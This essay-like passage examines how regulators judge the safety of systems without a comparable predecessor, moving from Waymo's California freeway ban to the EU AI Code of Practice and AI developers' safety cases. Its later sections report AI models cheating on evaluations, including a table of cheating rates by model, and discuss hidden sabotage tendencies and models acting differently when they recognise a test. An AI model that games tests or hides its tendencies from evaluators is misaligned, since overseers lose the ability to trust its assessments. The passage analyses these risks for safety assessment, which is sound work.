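
The record also comes only from cities that get little snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where higher speeds could make a rare mistake much more dangerous. Waymo estimates its software's potential to save lives partly by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but people caused these crashes, so they don't include any that only software would cause.

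### Off the freeways

In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car appeared to try to bypass a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing on the state's freeways from 11 November. The DMV considered the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because construction workers and equipment were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

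Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, so counting crashes would not have revealed the problem. A good record on city streets also could not show that the cars would recognise a closed lane on a freeway, because freeways were a new operating domain.

The DMV had already imposed restrictions and required corrective action after similar incidents in May. In June, according to a report linked by KQED, Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them from driving into highway construction zones. The November incidents showed that the problem remained, whether the fix did not work or did not cover every kind of closure. The DMV will not lift the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

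California's order allowed Waymo to continue on city streets, where its record was much better. The company went further than the order and paused freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The wider pause was sensible because the same software could make the same mistake in Arizona.

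### Safer than whom?

A robotaxi has no comparable older machine, but regulators can compare it with millions of human drivers. They still have to choose which ones. Waymo uses the average of all driving in an area, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes the cars have prevented, but a passenger or pedestrian might reasonably expect a commercial driver to be safer than average.

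Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads should be safer than they would be without the vehicles, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government proposed ten principles in June 2026, including obedience to traffic law and the Highway Code.

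A third option is an absolute limit that does not depend on human performance, like the one death per million flight hours that SORA allows for drones. In the table below, the limit of 0.5 and the competitor called the newcomer are invented, as is the assumption that a careful and competent driver has half the average rate of injury crashes.

| Standard | Injury crashes allowed per million miles | Waymo, at 0.67 | Newcomer, at 2.5 |
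|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.77 | Pass | Pass |
| Careful and competent driver | 1.89 | Pass | Fail |
| Absolute limit | 0.5 | Fail | Fail |

Waymo would fail the second standard only if careful drivers' rate were below about 18 percent of the average rate. The newcomer's result is less robust, because it meets the average standard across all the cities combined but would fail it in Phoenix, where the human rate is 1.95.

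An absolute limit is simple and works for machines that don't replace a human operator. But it can exclude a car that would prevent most of today's injuries. These figures also count crashes regardless of fault, so a robotaxi could exceed the limit because other drivers hit it.

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls the careful and competent driver the existing legal benchmark for judging human driving. This benchmark is hard to quantify. A court can ask whether a careful driver would have overtaken on a particular bend, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo has the same problem with a driver it models in simulation, who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. Real people are in that state only some of the time, so there is no mileage from which to calculate their crash rate.

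Regulators will probably have to apply the British standard to specific situations, which could change how they judge Waymo's freeway driving. Its cars crash less often than the average driver on city streets, and the construction incidents injured nobody, but a careful and competent driver does not enter a closed work zone.

Britain's two aims can also conflict. The newcomer would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would not be as safe as a careful driver. A car could also meet the careful-driver standard and still increase crashes if people used it instead of trains. At Waymo's injury rate, though, injury crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced.

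### Who takes the early risk?

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but pedestrians in front of it and road workers on Route 101 don't choose to be exposed to it. If the car is less safe than expected, these people may be the first to be hurt, while the company gets most of the data and revenue. It would be wrong to treat them as test subjects merely because what the company learns from their injuries would improve the next version.

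People accept a similar risk from learner drivers, who also improve by practising among the public. But a learner has an instructor, and the other learners don't all repeat one learner's mistake.

Delaying release also harms people who have no say in it. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, keeping a fleet of this size off the road for a year would mean about 46 more such crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

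RAND's modelling is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it starts with a car that is already safer. Before release, nobody knows whether that is true. Suppose a regulator thinks a new car will either halve or double the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The company wants to drive a billion miles in its first year:

| Release in the first year | If the car halves the rate | If it doubles the rate |
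|---|---|---|
| 1 billion miles | 105 serious crashes prevented | 210 more serious crashes |
| 10 million miles | 1 prevented | 2 more |

If the car is good, a year at the smaller scale would mean about 104 serious crashes that the larger release would have prevented. But the regulator may not need a year. After two million miles, or about ten weeks, a good car would have had about four injury crashes of any severity and a bad one about 15. If serious crashes follow the same pattern as minor ones, the company can then start to expand. Staged release is therefore much easier to justify if the regulator uses the data quickly, so that a successful fleet doesn't wait months for paperwork.

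If a car reduced total injuries by protecting its passengers but put cyclists at greater risk, the cyclists would still have a fair complaint. Waymo reports injury crashes separately for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and they are at least 82 percent lower for each group, but it has no separate figure for road workers. Regulators could require one before reopening the freeways. Because injuries to workers are rare, the figure would probably have to count incursions into work zones.

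A government can ask the public what risks people will accept, even though it cannot ask every pedestrian for consent. Britain has invited comments on its draft principles from anyone, with or without technical expertise, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). This gives people a say in the rules, but a cyclist who objects will still share the road with the cars.

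### Noticing a problem in time

In-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting safety data after release, helps with both ethical objections. It shortens the public's exposure to a bad system. It also makes an earlier release easier to defend, because the regulator can correct a mistaken approval. Both benefits depend on the regulator seeing problems quickly and having the power to act on them.

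How quickly a limited release can build the missing record depends on which outcomes are counted. At Waymo's current rate and four million miles a week, its cars have about 11 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, the regulator would probably notice within a month or two. Serious-injury crashes happen only two or three times a year at that mileage, so a doubling could go unnoticed for years. Detecting a change from deaths alone would take even longer.

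Regulators therefore need reports of events that happen more often than serious accidents and sometimes precede them. California's new rules expand reporting to cover system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, as well as collisions and miles driven, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A falling count of these events does not always mean greater safety. For example, a company could reduce hard braking by making its cars slower to brake for pedestrians.

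The DMV can respond by limiting a fleet's size, locations, speed or the weather in which it drives. Such limits make it easier to act on early evidence, because the regulator does not have to choose between ignoring a problem and closing the whole service. If the cars are safer than people, limits also preserve more of the benefits than closure would. In Britain, the Department for Transport says its principles may also guide the monitoring of vehicles after authorisation.

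Federal monitoring in the United States is less complete. Companies must report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive or whether a human was driving. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so the IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. It concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Requiring every company to report its mileage would improve the system with little effort.

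Even detailed reports are useful only if companies write them honestly. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the California DMV accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. That penalty gives other companies a strong reason to report accurately, but it came after the pedestrian was injured.

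## How does the problem appear in general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually do have predecessors. The developer of a new model probably released a similar one a few months earlier and tested it at some length. The developer then has to decide how many of those tests to repeat on the new model.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows lighter scrutiny of a "similarly safe or safer model". The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

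### Similarly safe or safer

A company makes the comparison one risk at a time, so a new model can count as similar for biological weapons but not for hacking. The company first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has the report.
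2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
3. Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then match the reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The two models must also have no known differences in design, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The company must allow a safety margin for what it does not know.

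| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| A new report every six months, for a company's most capable models | Not required if the model is similar for every identified risk |
| A public summary of the report | Not required |
| A report to the AI Office | Required, with a justification of the similarity |

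A new model's benchmark scores must not be higher than the reference model's, so a company's most capable new model will rarely qualify. The rule mostly helps cheaper or smaller versions. This is sensible, because wrongly judging two models to be similar would do the most harm for the most capable models. Read strictly, the code also prevents small differences from adding up over a chain of comparisons, because a model that skipped part of the full assessment cannot become the next reference.

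The date in the first condition is a weakness because it lets a model from before July 2025 serve as the reference even if nobody ever fully assessed it. European railway law, by contrast, requires that a reference system would still qualify for approval today. The exemption will matter less as those older models fall further behind newer ones.

A company with no earlier model of its own will struggle to use a competitor's for comparison, much as a newcomer to aviation would struggle to get a rival's design data. Even published results may not help. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

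If a reference model loses its status, perhaps after a serious incident, the company has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped. The similar model can stay on the market in the meantime.

### Who checks the comparison?

As of September 2026, the Commission offered only the July 2025 text and mentioned no amendment, but enforcement had begun. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked additional questions of companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

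Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessments in response. The answers could matter for judging similarity, because an incident can be a reason to stop treating a model as a safe reference.

The company chooses the benchmarks, the safety margin and what counts as a minor increase. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the Office is enforcing rules using definitions that companies partly set. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. An open letter that Uuk describes goes further, asking the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their evaluation results.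 Verification seems more useful than a taxonomy for similarity claims, and the AI Office could start by rerunning a few of the lightweight benchmarks on both models.

### What the companies' own policies compare

Anthropic used to have a numerical test for when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required one if the model was notably more capable than the last model to be comprehensively assessed. "Notably more capable" meant a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

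Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, replaces fixed safety levels with a requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that a single analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that each release would not need a new one. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

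The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, compared the EU code with company policies, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025). Under OpenAI's framework, the company considers whether a new or updated model could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the existing safeguards report does not address. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

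OpenAI compares a model with a threshold, while Google DeepMind compares it with an earlier version. Under OpenAI's approach, two very different models can both need no extra work if both are clearly below the threshold. Under Google DeepMind's, a large improvement would count even far below any threshold, but someone has to decide what "materially" means. The EU code is stricter than either, since one higher benchmark score can be enough to rule out similarity.

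The clearest worked example is Anthropic's pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), which listed the conditions under which the same argument would cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release so that the argument could easily be applied to later models, which have no such evidence on their first day.

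### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an attractive measure of similarity because a company can count it before running any tests. The EU already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to decide which models pose systemic risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives good reasons not to rely on training compute. He writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

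Suppose a company trains one model a year, always with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, while its algorithms become three times as efficient each year (a figure Anthropic's policy uses as an example). This year's model takes the same raw compute as last year's, but matching its capabilities with last year's methods would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The company would pass Anthropic's old fourfold limit in about 15 months without increasing the compute it uses per model.

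Kaplan's point is a much weaker objection to effective compute, which is meant to include better algorithms. But engineers can't count effective compute directly and have to infer it, largely from how well models perform, so the estimate is only as reliable as the tests. Raw compute is still useful for identifying some models that need a full assessment, because a model that took ten times as much as its predecessor probably does. But it can't rule out the need for one, because a model that took the same amount may need it too.

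### Benchmark scores

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale can show whether a new model is a big leap or a small increment, because a point on a benchmark does not always represent the same amount of capability. The EU's main test partly avoids this objection because it depends only on whether the new score is higher, which does not require points to be of equal value. The objection still applies to the exception for minor increases, because someone has to decide how much three extra points on a virology test matter.

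Random error is also a problem. Suppose a company uses ten benchmarks, each with 500 questions picked at random for each model, and the two models are equally good and would average 80 percent on every benchmark. The new model still has about a 91 percent chance of scoring more than two points higher on at least one. To pass an equally good model 95 percent of the time, the company would have to ignore differences of up to about 6.5 points, and it would then miss a real improvement of that size on one benchmark about half the time. Asking four times as many questions would halve the margin but make the benchmarks less lightweight.

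Models can also get high scores by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. The UK's AI Security Institute found such behaviour in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. This is a safety problem when the reference model cheated and the new one did not, because equal scores would then hide a real increase in capability.

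### Two Google models

Gray Swan (2026), a security company, measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 628 of 1,000 runs. Gemini 4 Neon's rate would have predicted 80, so Neon was a poor guide to Flash even though Google made both. The difference is too large to be chance. If every run of a scenario gave the same result, there would effectively be only 25 tests, with about 2 failures for Neon and 16 for Flash. Even then, the 95 percent confidence intervals would not overlap, at roughly 1 to 26 percent for Neon and 43 to 82 percent for Flash. On the same pessimistic assumption, 25 scenarios could not clearly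 separate Neon from GPT-6.2 Astra.

The comparison also shows a risk in the words "or safer". Google has generally used the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, so Gemini 3.8 Flash probably scores lower than Neon on tests of capability. If so, it could pass the EU's benchmark condition with Neon as the reference, despite cheating almost eight times as often. The condition about tendencies ought to prevent this, but it covers only known differences, so it works only if the company has measured those tendencies.

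Gray Swan's figures do not show that failure rates jump with each new version. The two Google models belong to different generations and probably differ in size, so neither is simply an update of the other. The rate from 25 chosen scenarios may also differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use, and cheating on a task is very different from helping someone build a weapon. Testing how well one version's failure rate predicts the next version's would require running the same scenarios on many pairs of consecutive versions.

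### What a safety case for a model argues

A safety case for the survey boat can describe one harbour, but no safety case can describe every use of a model that people turn to for legal advice, programming and thousands of other things. Developers therefore start from a harm and ask how a model could contribute to it. The EU code requires them to cover four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

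The easiest argument for a model's safety is that the model is too weak to cause the harm in question. Anthropic expects early arguments against sabotage by AI systems to rely heavily on such limits in capability. As models improve, developers have to argue instead that safeguards will stop misuse and that the model has no tendency to cause harm on its own.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument of this second kind. It concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The main claims include:

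- the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that testing has missed;
- severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely;
- if a model were misaligned in this way, other measures would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe;
- the list of ways in which harm could happen is sufficient.

Anthropic supports its judgment of "very unlikely" with four weaker claims. Experience with its earlier models and direct testing of the new ones each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with deliberately adversarial training and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the new models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. Together, these claims can strongly support the conclusion if they are independent. But if models behave differently when they recognise a test, both the older models' good record and the new models'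 test results could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations, along with the chance that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic also used earlier models as evidence in its February report and its April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. How much this evidence adds depends on how likely the problem was to show up in those models. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 5 percent chance that a company's training method gives all its models a hidden tendency to sabotage, and that tests of ten earlier models then find no sign of it. If testing had an independent 50 percent chance of revealing the tendency in each model, the probability that it exists would fall to about one in 20,000. If that chance was only 1 percent, perhaps because the earlier models were too weak to attempt serious sabotage, the probability would still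 be about 4.5 percent.

The missing record therefore matters most for the worst outcomes. No model has caused the kind of global catastrophe that these safety cases are about, but most earlier models could not have caused one, so their clean record is little evidence about a model that could.

A safety case can also fail to cover a change in how people use the model. According to GovAI, biological evaluations have mostly looked at standard public access and paid less attention to arrangements such as trusted access programmes. A company that relaxes the safeguards for trusted users changes the risk without changing the model.

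Outside reviewers can help find such gaps, though much of the evidence is not public. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers automated research and noted that it relied substantially on non-public evidence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, but an ordinary reader could not have checked the argument. The August report also includes a review by Claude itself. This review may catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy, and Anthropic warns in its own policy that capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence used to assess them.

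### The case for using the predecessor

People who favour lighter testing can reply that the lack of a comparable predecessor is much less of a problem for general-purpose AI than for a pilotless air taxi. A company often builds each new version by much the same methods as the previous one, which millions of people may have used. The EU code reflects part of this reasoning, since it does not require companies to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

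Repeating every evaluation would also be slow. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company that released a version every month would spend almost the whole month on each round, and its evaluators would have little time to invent better tests.

This argument is convincing for small updates and for failures that happen often. In those cases, the predecessor is most useful as a baseline. Suppose the old version cheats in 4 percent of runs and an update doubles that rate. A thousand runs of the same scenarios would produce about 80 cases instead of 40, a clear difference. A company could probably get this result within a day, so it would not have to assume that the old rate still applied.

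The argument from a predecessor's record is much weaker when the new model can do something dangerous that its predecessor could not. A model whose average scores rise only slightly may be able to complete the last step of a task that every earlier version failed. Comparing the two models can reveal the new ability, but the old model's record cannot show how people will use it or whether safeguards that nobody has yet had a strong reason to attack will hold.
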